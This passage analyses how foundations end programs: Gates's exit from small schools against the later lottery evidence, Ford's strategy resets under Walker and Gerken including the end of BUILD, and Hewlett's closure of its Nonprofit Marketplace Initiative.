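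The evidence that small schools got students to college is weaker for those who were far behind, the group the foundation had mainly wanted to help. In the study by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, students with above-median scores on arrival became 9 percentage points more likely to enroll in college. The estimate for the rest was 5 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. MDRC also found larger gains in enrollment and degrees among students who were already proficient in math.

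### Chicago

Chicago opened 22 small high schools between 2002 and 2006. Barrow and colleagues had no lotteries to use, so they compared students from the same neighborhood who lived closer to or farther from a small school. Students who live closer are more likely to attend.

They estimated that attending a small school raised on-time graduation by 20 points from a base of 48 percent. Test scores did not improve.

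A foundation looking only at graduation rates would have missed the small schools' effect on graduation. The schools graduated 49.4 percent of their students on time, compared with 48.3 percent of those students' former eighth-grade classmates. But the small-school students had started out about 0.2 standard deviations behind those classmates in math and reading, and more of them had disabilities.

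The estimate of 20 points is less secure than the New York results. It assumes that, within a neighborhood, living near a small school affects graduation only by making a student more likely to attend one, but students' homes were not assigned at random. It is also about twice the lottery estimates. But Amy Ellen Schwartz, Leanna Stiefel and Matthew Wiswall also used distance in a New York study and found a gain of 17 points, so the difference may come from the method or which students it captures rather than from the city.

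Barrow and colleagues cite earlier research in Chicago that found similar results for new schools and conversions, which also complicates the view that only the new schools worked. The city nevertheless merged most of its converted schools back into large ones between 2008 and 2011.

### What the lotteries cannot show

Schools hold admission lotteries only when they have more applicants than seats, so the New York results cover only students who applied to oversubscribed schools. They provide no direct evidence about unpopular small schools, which may well have been worse. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues' lottery sample included no students who needed special education or were still learning English, because the city often placed those students by hand and let new schools add services for them over three years. MDRC, using a different sample, did report gains for special education students.

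In *Are small high schools the magic bullet*, Ravitch (2014) rejects the comparison altogether because of this early exclusion and the extra money and space. The objection has some force because, although chance made the lottery winners and losers alike, the winners' schoolmates had arrived with math scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those of the losers' schoolmates. Part of the benefit may have come from these classmates. A city could not extend that part to every student by opening more small schools, because the number of well-prepared classmates is limited.

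Lottery comparisons also don't measure how the reform affected the rest of the city. Bloom and Unterman report in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* that the losers went to more than 200 other high schools. The reform changed many of those schools. Enrollment rose in the remaining large schools while the new ones were still adding grades. If crowding hurt the students there, the gap between winners and losers overstates the reform's benefit to the city. If the other schools improved over the same years, as some research cited by Chalkbeat suggests, the gap may understate the total gain.

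The lottery studies' biggest omission is the students in the schools that closed. Those teenagers had never entered a lottery for the ninth-grade seats that replaced their school, so the studies can't show whether the last classes there did better or worse because of the closure. MDRC also compares small schools with the other high schools open at the time, not with the failing schools they replaced. Those failing schools had graduated fewer than 45 percent of their students, so future students in the same neighborhoods probably gained more than the lottery results suggest.

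### Did the foundation leave before the evidence was in?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The foundation tells its evaluators that it will end their study early |
| June 2006 | Education Week reports Schneider's finding of no significant advantage for urban and minority students |
| September 2008 | Shear and colleagues publish the five-year evaluation |
| November 2008 | Gates announces the new strategy |
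| June 2010 | MDRC publishes its first lottery results from New York |
| 2013 | Barrow and colleagues release the first version of their Chicago study |
| October 2013 | Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues release their lottery study |
| January 2026 | MDRC reports on college degrees and earnings |

The first students in the study by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues started high school in fall 2004 and were due to graduate in summer 2008. No lottery study could have measured their graduation rates much before Gates's speech, and the first one appeared 19 months after it. The foundation left before the best evidence was available. Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent* counted the 2013 lottery study as the sixth rigorous study to find benefits.

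Others argue that New York succeeded because of conditions that other cities lacked. Frederick Hess wrote in an Education Week opinion blog (2014) that pilot programs get enthusiasm, foundation money, expert help and contract waivers that imitators find hard to reproduce. Joel Klein, who ran New York's schools during the reform, argues in a Hechinger Report column by Jill Barshay (republished by FutureEd) that other cities simply divided large schools without building new cultures. In New York, would-be principals had to submit detailed proposals, the schools opened one grade at a time, and the teachers' union took part in hiring. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2017) rated the New York evidence highly but wanted a randomized trial elsewhere before assuming that the results would carry over.

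The Chicago results are some evidence against this view, at least for graduation, and so is the finding by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues that no single intermediary accounted for the gains. New York schools that opened after the foundation's last major pledge in 2005 seemed to do at least as well as the earlier ones, although the lotteries covered only 13 of the 33 later programs. The approach may have depended more on a committed school district than on continued money from Gates.

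The foundation had reasonable grounds in 2008 to stop paying for conversions, which had shown little benefit in its own evaluation. It had much weaker grounds to stop funding new schools, because the same evaluation had found encouraging results for them and had ended too early to measure graduation. It still ended its small-schools giving in New York, where the gains turned out to be best documented. It could have waited for a lottery study, the kind of evidence the Gateses recommended to Obama that December.

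Even good results would not have settled whether the foundation should keep funding small schools. It put about $150 million into New York's small schools, and at least 60,000 students enrolled in them between 2004 and 2010, which comes to at most $2,500 per student. If all of them gained as much as the lottery students did, the schools produced roughly 5,700 additional graduates, at about $26,000 of Gates money each. This leaves out public spending and other donors, and later students benefited at no further cost to the foundation. Gates could have accepted these figures and still believed that better teaching would do more per dollar. He could also have pointed out that other districts were not copying New York, which the lottery results did not change.

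New York's schools mostly survived the foundation's exit. By 2013, only 13 of the 151 programs had closed, whereas Milwaukee had lost 19 of its 42 schools by early 2011. New York had made small schools part of its own policy and paid their operating costs. Even there, the intermediaries were less secure. In 2011 the city ended its contract with Replications, a nonprofit that had opened several of the schools, saying the group was better at starting schools than at managing them.

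## How new presidents remade the Ford Foundation's grantmaking

The Ford Foundation has replaced its strategy twice in eleven years, each time under a fairly new president. Darren Walker reorganized its grantmaking around inequality in 2015, and Heather Gerken announced in October 2026 that the foundation would concentrate on democracy. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the foundation in 1936, but it is now independent of the car company. It has an endowment of about $18 billion and more than 2,300 grantees, according to *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026).

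### Walker's overhaul in 2015

Walker became president in 2013. A year later he asked people for candid feedback about the foundation and received more than 2,000 emails, which he summarized in a message the foundation published in June 2015. Many people thought Ford's work was too scattered, but most of the feedback was about how it gave money. Grantees complained that Ford's preference for funding specific projects pushed them toward small, short-term results and away from long-term planning.

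In the same message, Walker announced the focus on inequality. He and his colleagues had studied global trends such as extremism and climate change, and kept coming back to inequality. They then asked the staff of Ford's 11 offices what caused it in each region. The answers were similar everywhere, and Ford based its new program areas on them. But Ford had already chosen inequality when it asked, so the answers are little evidence that it chose the right theme. Walker did not cite poor results from the existing programs as a reason to replace them.

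In his second announcement, which the Ford Foundation published in November, Walker reduced 35 initiatives to 15 "lines of work." Ford had averaged more than 4,000 active grants a year, and Walker expected the number to fall by up to 20 percent, or about 800 grants, over the next two years. To decide what to cut, he and his staff had considered how central the work was to addressing inequality, how much progress each grantee had made toward its goals, and what other philanthropic money was available.

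Walker explained that some of the areas Ford was leaving had made measurable progress or attracted new donors. Under these last two criteria, an organization could lose its grant because it had nearly reached its goals or had persuaded other foundations to join in.

Ford dropped its work on LGBT issues in the United States, microfinance (small loans and other financial services for poor people) and conditional cash transfers in Latin America (payments to poor families that meet conditions such as keeping their children in school). It also stopped funding longer school days, new arts spaces and work on religion in public life. Grantees could not have guessed all of these cuts from Walker's earlier message. In June, five months before the cut to microfinance, he had named it among the pioneering movements Ford had helped to start.

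Walker said that grantees losing support had already been notified and that a number of them would get final grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation Spells Out Cuts to Make Way for Its Shift* (2015). Ford also kept making grants during its two years of planning. Nonprofit Quarterly welcomed this because nonprofits can never stop work for a few months to reconsider their direction.

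Grantees that survived the cuts got better terms. Ford raised its overhead rate on project grants from 10 to 20 percent and promised $1 billion over five years to strengthen selected organizations. The overhaul gave fewer grantees more money each and made some of them more dependent on Ford.

### Did other donors replace Ford in LGBT work?

Ford had spent $67 million on LGBT issues in the United States over ten years. Walker, who is gay, said that serious barriers remained but that more philanthropic money was now going toward addressing them. He moved Ford's LGBT work abroad, where he thought the need for money and allies was greater.

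His reasoning depends on other donors replacing Ford's grants, and he offered little evidence that they would. Neither his announcement nor the Chronicle's report identifies the new donors or the amounts they gave. Even if the field receives more money, a particular organization may not be able to replace its Ford grant. A new donor might prefer to fund marriage lawsuits rather than the shelter or legal clinic that had just lost Ford's support.

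A foundation that leaves a field because new donors have arrived is relying on those donors to stay, but they can also leave. In October 2026, Gerken reaffirmed Ford's support for LGBTQ causes, racial justice and immigrants, and told the Associated Press that "not everyone is staying" in this work (Pollard, 2026, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*).

### How BUILD worked

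The $1 billion went to a program called Building Institutions and Networks, or BUILD, which was Walker's answer to the complaints about project grants. Ford committed another $1 billion in 2021. Each full grantee received a five-year grant, ranging from about $2 million to more than $10 million. Much of the money was general operating support, and the rest paid for strengthening the organization itself, such as by improving its financial systems or digital security. Ford also supplied consultants and brought grantees together to learn from one another.

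When the Ford Foundation extended its BUILD program, it explained that its program teams chose organizations from among its existing grantees, rather than taking applications, and decided case by case whether to renew them. The foundation expected most BUILD grantees to keep receiving some Ford money even if they did not get a second BUILD grant.

A five-year grant delays the effect of a reset but does not prevent it. The Ford Foundation's *Letting grantees lead*, an early account of lessons from BUILD, acknowledged that a strategy change could turn long-term support into "a de facto tie-off grant." The grantee would still get its five years of money, but it would have planned for a partnership that was already ending.

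Sources differ on how many organizations BUILD funded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025) gives 574 in 47 countries. A month later, Root (2025), in *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't*, reported 350 in 30 countries, citing an email from Ford. The smaller number is probably out of date, because the consulting firm that evaluated BUILD was already using "over 350" two years earlier (NIRAS, 2023). BUILD's director gave a figure of nearly 550 in BusinessDay's *As Ford Foundation celebrates transformative impact of BUILD Initiative*, and a Ford Foundation page gives more than 560. The larger counts may also include some minor recipients, because at least one organization received only a one-year payment under BUILD.

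### What the evaluation found

Ford hired NIRAS to study BUILD starting in 2018. The final report, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), covers the 289 organizations that received their first BUILD grants between 2016 and 2019. The evaluators surveyed all of them and got 110 usable responses (38 percent). They also interviewed 27 grantees chosen at random within categories such as region and grant size, held four focus groups, and checked grantees' accounts against outside sources such as news articles and government reports.

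Eighty-three percent of the grantees that completed the survey said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission. They described hiring staff, clarifying their strategies and coping better with crises such as the pandemic. Grantees in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East were more likely than American ones to credit BUILD with improving their leadership and governance, perhaps because few other funders there offer long-term, flexible money.

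These answers show that grantees valued the program. They are weaker evidence that it made the grantees more effective, because the evaluators had no comparison group of similar organizations without BUILD grants. Ford chose the grantees, and its program officers may have picked organizations that were already improving. The evaluators also could not get annual financial statements from most grantees, so they could not measure whether finances had improved.

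The survey is even less informative about what happens after funding ends. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues compared grantees by what followed their first BUILD grant.

| What followed the first BUILD grant | Respondents | Said BUILD helped their mission "to a large extent" | Said they were more financially resilient than before BUILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second BUILD grant | 32 | 91% | 88% |
| Other Ford funding | 25 | 84% | 84% |
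| No decision yet | 26 | 77% | 88% |

Grantees with a second BUILD grant seem to have had greater impact, but the groups are small. If there were no real difference between the first and last groups, a gap of 14 points or more would appear by chance about 15 percent of the time. The evaluators add that program officers may have renewed the grantees they thought were doing best. Only five respondents knew they would get no more money from Ford, too few to analyze. Any organization that had closed after losing its grant could not have answered the survey.

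A second round of data collection might have filled this gap, because more of the first grants would have ended by then. According to the report, Ford canceled it because the first round had produced clear findings and the foundation needed time and effort for its coming change of leadership. Ford lost a chance to learn what happened to its grantees, as the Gates Foundation did when it stopped its small-schools study.

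### Three grantees and the notice they got

BUILD could prepare an organization to lose its grant. One example is the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group whose income used to rise in recessions, when donors worried about unemployment, and fall when jobs were plentiful. Its first BUILD grant was $12 million over five years. Its president, Rebecca Dixon, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Ford's program officers began preparing her for the end of the money as soon as the grant arrived.

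The group hired its first human resources team, added fundraising and advocacy staff, and brought in finance specialists to test its budget under different scenarios. Its assets rose from less than $14 million in 2016 to more than $26 million in 2024, with new money from the Gates, Rockefeller and Surdna foundations among others. Dixon also credits the larger staff with helping to win higher federal unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

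Hiring permanent staff on a grant that will end is risky, but it seems to have worked here. Dixon's organization is one of the program's successes, though, and some of its new donors might have given even without BUILD, because the pandemic made unemployment benefits front-page news.

ROC United, which represents restaurant workers, had a harder time. BUILD supplied about 20 percent of its budget, and its former president, Sekou Siby, told the evaluators that it did not learn early enough whether the grant would be renewed. It could not tell whether to hire more people, or how to do its work without them. Fern, an environmental group, relied on BUILD for 10 to 15 percent of its budget and knew early on that there would be no second grant. Its finance manager said that knowing this and having a close relationship with the program officer had helped.

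The BUILD team aimed to discuss the future with each grantee at least a year before its grant ended, but late notice was common. In early 2024, a quarter of grantees still did not know what would follow, including 56 percent of those whose grants had started in 2019 and were due to end in 2024. Some got a one-year extension while they waited. The share of grantees who said this uncertainty disrupted their planning rose from 25 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2024.

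Uncertainty about what would follow also reduced the benefit of a long grant. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues found that some grantees began cutting back the improvements they were paying for with BUILD money as early as the third year, because they didn't know what would come after the fifth. Those organizations could plan confidently for only about two years of a five-year grant. The evaluators also found that program officers had not clearly documented why they renewed some grantees and not others, and that different teams used different criteria, so grantees could not work out their chances of renewal from the rules.

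### Why Walker ended BUILD

Ford ended BUILD shortly before Gerken took over on November 3, 2025. During his last week as president, Walker told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he wanted to "create the space for her" to decide what came next. He also said BUILD had served its purpose by changing the rest of the foundation. When he arrived, 20 percent of Ford's grants were for general operations, and by 2025, he said, grantees could decide how to use 80 percent.

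Some evidence supports Walker's second reason. About two years into BUILD, Kathy Reich, its director at the time, was already saying that her job would not be done until Ford made similar grants everywhere, according to *One of the Country’s Largest Foundations*, an early profile of the program. But a program can influence the rest of a foundation without closing, and Ford had not yet explained how it would preserve the approach.

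The decision to end BUILD came nine months after the favorable evaluation was finished, so bad results cannot explain it. BUILD is one of the clearest cases of leadership change ending a program with good results, although the departing president closed his own program before his successor arrived. Gerken doesn't seem to have wanted it to end. Ford told Root that she strongly supported BUILD and looked forward to its next version.

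Ford promised to pay the roughly $130 million it still owed under existing grants. It also offered BUILD grantees transition help through a program called Life After BUILD Support, which could lead to a grant from another Ford program or a final (tie-off) grant. This is generous by the standards of other resets, because Ford did not cut grants off midway and had always meant the second $1 billion to run only through 2026.

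The complaints were mostly about communication and delay. Pia Infante, whose Trust Based Philanthropy Project had received the one-year BUILD payment, said she heard the news secondhand, long before Ford contacted her. Kris Putnam-Walkerly, a consultant to foundations, said that departing presidents often wind down work for their successors, but questioned why Ford would end a program that worked. She expected doing so to add years of delay. Camille Emefa Acey, who advises organizations on closing, asked Root whom former grantees should now call.

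### Gerken's overhaul in 2026

Gerken, an expert on constitutional and election law, was dean of Yale Law School before she came to Ford. She announced her strategy on October 22, 2026, less than a year after she started. Her theory of change is that Ford's other goals depend on democratic institutions. She told Pollard that without the rule of law and a functioning election system, everything else Ford cares about will "fall apart."

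The NonProfit Times' *Ford Foundation Unveils 7-Point Funding Realignment* (2026) lists Ford's seven new funding areas: democratic governance and the rule of law; just and inclusive economies; information as a public good; safety, justice and fairness; gender equality; global cooperation; and racial justice. Ford will publish a strategy for each during 2027. From January, program staff will move into three temporary units. One will design the new strategies, another will make grants during the transition, and the third will close the areas of work Ford is leaving.

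| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President took office | 2013 | November 2025 |
| Theme | Inequality | The foundations of democracy |
| Structure | 15 lines of work in seven areas | Seven areas, with details to follow in 2027 |
| Areas to be closed | Named with the new strategy | Not named when the strategy was announced |
| Flexible funding | $1 billion over five years for selected grantees | At least half of the program grant budget |

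Gerken calls the change "an evolution, not a revolution." The continuity is clear in inclusive economies and in gender and racial justice, which were also among Ford's areas in 2015. But the 2015 list also included creativity and free expression, as well as youth opportunity and learning, and no 2026 area has a title similar to either. Arts and youth groups have reason to worry, although Ford may still fund some of them under another heading. Walker told grantees in June 2015 that they would not necessarily lose support if their field was missing from his list, but some did lose it.

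Ford would not tell Pollard which grantees will lose funding. Nick Turner, its executive vice president for programs, said it was "too early to say." Walker had notified the grantees he was dropping before he announced the cuts publicly, whereas Gerken announced cuts before Ford had decided on them. Her approach gives grantees earlier warning, but thousands of organizations now have to plan for a loss that most may never suffer.

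The Ford Foundation's home page describes a "transition year" in which it will reorganize its grantmaking teams. Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) reports that program priorities are changing, according to Ford's FAQ on the transition, and so advises readers not to use Ford's database of current grants to predict future ones. It also recommends asking a program officer when a renewal decision could come and leaving any unsigned grant out of the budget. A grantee whose money runs out in mid-2027 may have to seek renewal before Ford has published the strategy for its field.

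The total available for grants may also shrink for a while. Ford expects to make about $700 million in grants in 2027, though it says the figure could rise. The NonProfit Times puts Ford's average annual grantmaking and other gifts at $973 million. The drop would be 28 percent if the two figures were comparable, but they may not be, because the larger one includes other gifts.

### The 50 percent floor

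In November 2026, the Ford Foundation announced that at least half of its annual program grant budget would go to general operating support lasting three to five years. Starting in 2028, it will also spend 5 percent of that budget on strengthening organizations. On a budget of $700 million, the first share would be at least $350 million a year and the second $35 million. Ford's BUILD program spent about $200 million a year.

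So Ford revived the main idea of BUILD on a larger scale a year after the program closed. It may not be promising more flexible money than it already gives, though. In 2019, Reich said in Devex's *Ford Foundation puts the grantee in the driver's seat* that nearly half of Ford's grantmaking was going to larger, more flexible and longer grants, and a spokesperson told Root in 2025 that more than 80 percent of its grants were flexible and multiyear. If the 80 percent figure is comparable, Ford could cut its flexible funding substantially and still meet the floor. But the figure may be based on a broader definition that includes some grants that are shorter than three years or not for general operations.

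The floor also protects grantees as a group rather than individually. As Nonprofit Brief points out, it is a share of the budget, and Ford's announcement doesn't give a start date or describe any organization's next grant. Ford could meet the target by giving flexible five-year grants to new democracy groups while closing the programs that support its current grantees.

### Should a new president be free to start again?

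Both Ford presidents argued that the world had changed and the foundation had to change with it. Gerken said in a statement reported by Lake that conditions were different from those at the last strategy review. They clearly were, which may explain why she chose democracy, but it explains the timing less well. The world also changed a great deal between 2016 and 2025, a period that included a pandemic, yet Ford did not replace Walker's strategy until it had a new president.

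However, the board's priorities may explain both the choice of president and the new strategy. A board that hires an expert on elections probably already wants to do more about democracy, and the appointment would then be the first public sign of the reset. Gerken's first statement as president, almost a year before she announced the strategy, was about protecting the rule of law.

The best argument for giving presidents a free hand is that a foundation exists to serve the public, and funding its current grantees may not be the best way to do that. If every president had to keep every inherited program, Ford could add new work only as fast as its endowment grew. In 2014, many people outside the foundation complained to Walker that it was spread too thin, which supports the argument in his case.

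Critics reply that nonprofits do not have the same freedom. Monique Curry-Mims, a consultant, told Root that a nonprofit would fail to meet its donors' expectations if it dropped a program because it had a new leader. Amber Hamilton, who has led several nonprofits, said that Ford's rethinking "lands on a nonprofit's balance sheet," where other funders read it as a sign of risk. A reset can therefore make it harder for a grantee to replace the lost funding.

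Gerken's record suggests that a president can respond quickly without a reset. Before she announced the new strategy, she had doubled Ford's immigration budget for 2026 using funds she controlled, and Ford was giving $80 million that year to groups protecting election results. An emergency can justify spending like this immediately, but a lasting change of direction takes longer, which leaves time to warn grantees and make final grants.

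Those final grants need not be a large burden for a foundation as rich as Ford. If the new strategy closed programs that receive a fifth of its $700 million budget, an extra year of funding for all their grantees would cost $140 million, or about 0.8 percent of the endowment. If the money came out of the grant budget instead, new democracy groups would have to wait for it, which would be a real drawback if Gerken is right about the urgency. But Ford can spread the cost over several years, while a grantee that loses a fifth of its income may have to lay people off within months. Turner has promised to leave fields "with respect and grace and care and support," but the promise, as Pollard reported it, did not include a minimum notice period or a length for final grants.

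## How the Hewlett Foundation closed programs, and whether evidence or leadership decided it

Ford replaced its strategy under two new presidents, who both said the world had changed. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation closed its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative soon after changing presidents too, but said it based the decision on evidence. The initiative began in 2006 under Paul Brest and closed in 2014 under Larry Kramer. Hewlett published its reasons, critics disputed them, and one grantee wrote a long public assessment, so readers can check the stated reason against dates and documents.

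### How better information was supposed to change giving

Individuals make about 70 percent of charitable donations in the United States, and Hewlett wanted more of that money to reach charities with good results. Brest and a program officer, Jacob Harold, set out the idea with the consulting firm McKinsey in the foundation's *The Nonprofit Marketplace* (2008). They argued that giving lacked the steady flow of accurate information found on stock exchanges or eBay. They hypothesized that donors with such information would move money to the organizations doing the best work.

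This theory of change required nonprofits to produce good information about their performance, donors to want it, and websites and advisers to make it easy to find. If donors did not want the information, meeting the other two requirements would not change where the money went.

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving* (2014), GuideStar, which publishes nonprofit data, had received $3.6 million since 2007. Charity Navigator, which rates charities, had received $575,000. GiveWell, which researches charities in depth and recommends a few of them, got $500,000 over five years.

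The Chronicle put the whole initiative at $12 million over eight years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (2011), a request for bids from evaluators, put it at about $16.5 million since 2001. The different starting dates may explain the gap. A third figure, $65 million, covers all of Hewlett's grants to improve philanthropy since 2000.

### The 10 percent target

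Hewlett and its staff described the target in at least three ways.

| Source | What was supposed to happen |
|---|---|
| Hewlett's 2011 request for bids | High-quality performance information would influence 10 percent of individual donations, about $20 billion a year, by 2015 |
| Kramer's letter to the Chronicle, April 2014 | 10 percent of individual donors would become more evidence-based |
| Fay Twersky, head of Hewlett's philanthropy work, 2014 | 10 percent of individual giving would move from less effective to highly effective organizations |

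The foundation's 2014 announcement used nearly the same wording as the 2011 request, so that wording is the best guide to the target. Twersky's version is much harder to meet, because a donor who looks up a charity's results and then gives it the $100 she had already planned to give may count as influenced but has not changed her giving. Kramer's version counts people rather than dollars, although a few wealthy donors can account for a large share of giving.

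The main evidence against the initiative came from *Money for Good*, a 2010 donor study that Hewlett funded and Hope Consulting carried out. When Hewlett announced the closure, it cited the study's finding that only 3 percent of donors compared charities' performance when choosing where to give. Most gave out of loyalty, personal connection or religious commitment. The Chronicle's news report gave the figure as 2 percent and added that 35 percent of donors did some research.

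Some of that 35 percent might have counted toward the target as Hewlett first worded it, so the 3 percent figure cannot be compared directly with the 10 percent goal. The 3 percent figure is better evidence against Twersky's version, because donors who never compare charities are unlikely to move money to better ones.

Hewlett also had no direct measure of progress. In 2011, five years after the launch, it tracked donations made through charity information websites, use of those sites, the number of nonprofit profiles on them and the data links between them. None of these figures showed how much giving the information had influenced. In its request for bids, Hewlett therefore asked the evaluators to design a way to track donors' behavior over time.

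The target was also very large relative to the money spent. Even at the higher spending estimate of $16.5 million, each grant dollar would have had to influence more than $1,200 of donations every year.

The consulting firm Arabella Advisors completed the evaluation in 2012. Hewlett summarized the finding as "our grants have not made much of a dent" in how donors chose. Lucy Bernholz, a Stanford scholar who worked on the analysis, also said that rating groups covered only about 10,000 of nearly a million nonprofits. But those 10,000 included many of the largest. Ken Berger, Charity Navigator's chief executive, said that the 7,300 charities it rated received about half of all individual donations outside religion. Donors' lack of demand for ratings was probably a bigger obstacle than the gaps in coverage.

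### The dispute over the real reason

William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the change of president explained the closure better than the evaluation did. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* (2014), he pointed out that the survey Hewlett cited was already four years old. Hewlett had continued the program when the survey appeared, and a year later it began helping Charity Navigator add results to its ratings. Berger told Schambra that as late as 2012, Brest had called this the most important work in the nonprofit sector. Schambra also complained that Hewlett had heavily redacted the published evaluation.

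Brest had been close to the program. *Creating An Online Information Marketplace For Giving* (Chang and Meehan, 2008) describes him as the acting director of Hewlett's philanthropy program in fall 2007, while he was also the foundation's president. Harold, the program's other main champion, left in 2012 to run GuideStar.

Schambra had no inside knowledge of the decision, and he disliked the data-driven philanthropy the initiative promoted. But William Dietel, a former president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, also suspected that Kramer's arrival was important.

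Twersky flatly denied this when Hartnell interviewed her for Alliance magazine, saying she had led the analysis herself and made the recommendation to Kramer and the board. But she was part of the change in leadership, so her account doesn't rule it out as the cause. According to the Hewlett Foundation's summary of her letter answering Schambra, she acknowledged that "a whole new team" had used its arrival to take a fresh look, and added that the team also had several more years of experience and the new evaluation to draw on.

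Kramer insisted that the strategy had failed, not the grantees. They "did exactly what we asked," he told Albilal in *Funder's Forum*, but donors did not respond. This was fairer to grantees than Hewlett's explanation of an earlier program to improve communities. Nonprofit Quarterly complained that the foundation had suggested those communities weren't ready for its help.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

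When a program closes after a bad evaluation, either the evidence or the leadership could have decided it, because a president who had already lost interest would be glad to cite the evaluation. Facts that would be likely under one explanation and surprising under the other help tell them apart.

| What to check | Favors evidence | Favors leadership |
|---|---|---|
| When the foundation asked for the evaluation | Before it chose the new president | After the new president arrived |
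| What the old president did with similar findings | Cut or closed the program | Carried on |
| Other programs the new president inherited | Those with good results survive | They close whatever their results |
| Where the money goes | To other work on the same problem | To the new president's own causes |
| The new president's own programs | They close if they miss their targets | They get more time or easier targets |

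The timing of the evaluation favors Hewlett's account. Hewlett asked for bids in August 2011. Brest had announced that summer that he would leave, but the foundation did not name Kramer until March 28, 2012, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Picks Another Stanford Law Dean as New President* (2012). The evaluators' final report was due two days later. If they met that deadline, they could not have shaped their findings to suit Kramer.

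Brest's response to the 2010 survey also supports Schambra's account, though less clearly. A single survey of donors is weaker evidence than a survey followed by two more years without progress, so Hewlett could reasonably have continued in 2010 and stopped in 2014. In Hewlett's video about the closure, Brest said the initiative had no "discernable or measurable impact" on its goal. He had little reason to criticize his own program, so his verdict deserves some weight, but he gave it after he had left.

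Hewlett kept another strategy from Brest's time, which paid for research and publications about how to run foundations well. An outside evaluation in 2013 was favorable, but this is weaker support for the evidence explanation than it seems, because Hewlett applied a stricter test to the program it ended. The marketplace initiative had also produced plenty of information, and Hewlett closed it because donors did not use that information. Hewlett kept the research strategy, although Twersky told Hartnell that the foundation still knew too little about how people were using the research.

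Hewlett's spending does little to show which explanation is right. Twersky said the budget for improving philanthropy stayed intact, and Hewlett put some of it into a new joint effort with other funders to make foundations more open. Closing the marketplace initiative would hardly have helped pay for the cybersecurity program that began in 2014, one of Kramer's own causes. That program's first three large university grants totaled $45 million, about 30 times the initiative's annual spending.

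The last check is the most useful but the hardest to make, because it takes years. Kramer started four major programs, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Big Ideas, Big Giving*. The largest challenged free-market economic ideas and was spending more than $30 million a year when he left. Kramer said then that it was too early to judge the outcome. He had judged Brest's initiative after eight years, a year before its deadline, while the economics program was only about five years old. If Hewlett had set the economics program a numerical target and closed it for missing that target, that would be good evidence that it applied the same rule to everyone.

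Hewlett had also closed programs without a change of president. According to Inside Philanthropy's *As a Key Leader Exits, What is Next*, it ended its grants on trade and agriculture after the 2008 financial crisis shrank its endowment. Brest remained president for several more years.

These facts suggest that the evidence gave Hewlett a good reason to close the initiative and that the new team made closure more likely. Hewlett's stated reason was probably true but incomplete. Brest might have closed the initiative eventually, but he would more likely have changed the target or the methods first.

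### What GiveWell thought, and what happened to the grantees

GiveWell agreed that it may have been time to end the program but disagreed with Hewlett's reasoning. *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett’s Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (August 2014) called the 10 percent target unrealistic and unnecessary. GiveWell had argued for years that charity evaluators should serve small, committed audiences instead of trying to reach the average donor. It expected its own influence on donations alone to justify the program's entire $12 million.

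Lindsay Louie, who had taken over from Harold in a slightly different role, replied in the comments that the target may well have been unrealistic, but said Hewlett had seen no sign of progress toward it. The lack of progress is a better reason for closing the program than the missed target, because it would also apply if the goal had been more modest.

GiveWell was "very positive" about how Hewlett handled its exit. Hewlett told GiveWell of the decision well before announcing it publicly, answered its questions and renewed its two-year grant as a tie-off grant. GiveWell understood that other grantees got similar treatment. GiveWell still hoped for more Hewlett money, which is a reason to discount its praise, but it also criticized the foundation's strategy in the same post.

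The exit also came at a good time for GiveWell. Hewlett's first grant, $100,000 in late 2008, was crucial because GiveWell was little known and unsure it could raise enough to continue. By 2014 Hewlett was still giving about $100,000 a year, but that was less than 7 percent of GiveWell's budget, which had passed $1.5 million. Losing the grant five years earlier might have closed the organization. Elie Hassenfeld, its co-founder, told the Chronicle that the loss would test whether the people who used GiveWell's research would pay for it. They did, and by the early 2020s GiveWell was directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to charities.

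Berger, by contrast, told the Chronicle it was "not a happy day" and worried that Hewlett's departure would speed up a decline in foundation support for measuring nonprofits' performance. Charity Navigator nevertheless survived, and GuideStar merged with the Foundation Center in 2019 to form Candid. GuideStar may have had the best warning of any grantee. Before Harold became GuideStar's chief executive, he had been the contact for evaluators bidding on the study, and he had sat on GuideStar's board since January 2010 (GuideStar, 2012).

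These are the best-known grantees, so their survival is weak evidence of how the smaller ones fared. After the initiative, Hewlett helped found the Fund for Shared Insight, a joint effort to improve how foundations listen to the people they serve. That fund also closed, in 2026, after 12 years.

### Leaving conflict resolution

Ten years before it closed the marketplace initiative, Hewlett left a much larger field and gave almost the opposite reason. From 1984 to 2004 it spent $160 million on conflict resolution, the use of negotiation and mediation to settle disputes. The Hewlett Foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution* reports almost 900 grants to more than 320 organizations. Hewlett and several other large foundations helped build 18 university centers, groups of practitioners and the professional associations that connected them.

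The foundation says it made its final grants after it had "significantly advanced the techniques" of the field. It doesn't give a target the program reached, so this claim is harder to check than the one about the marketplace initiative. Leadership could have played a part here too, because the program was 16 years old when Brest became president, and it ended four years after that.

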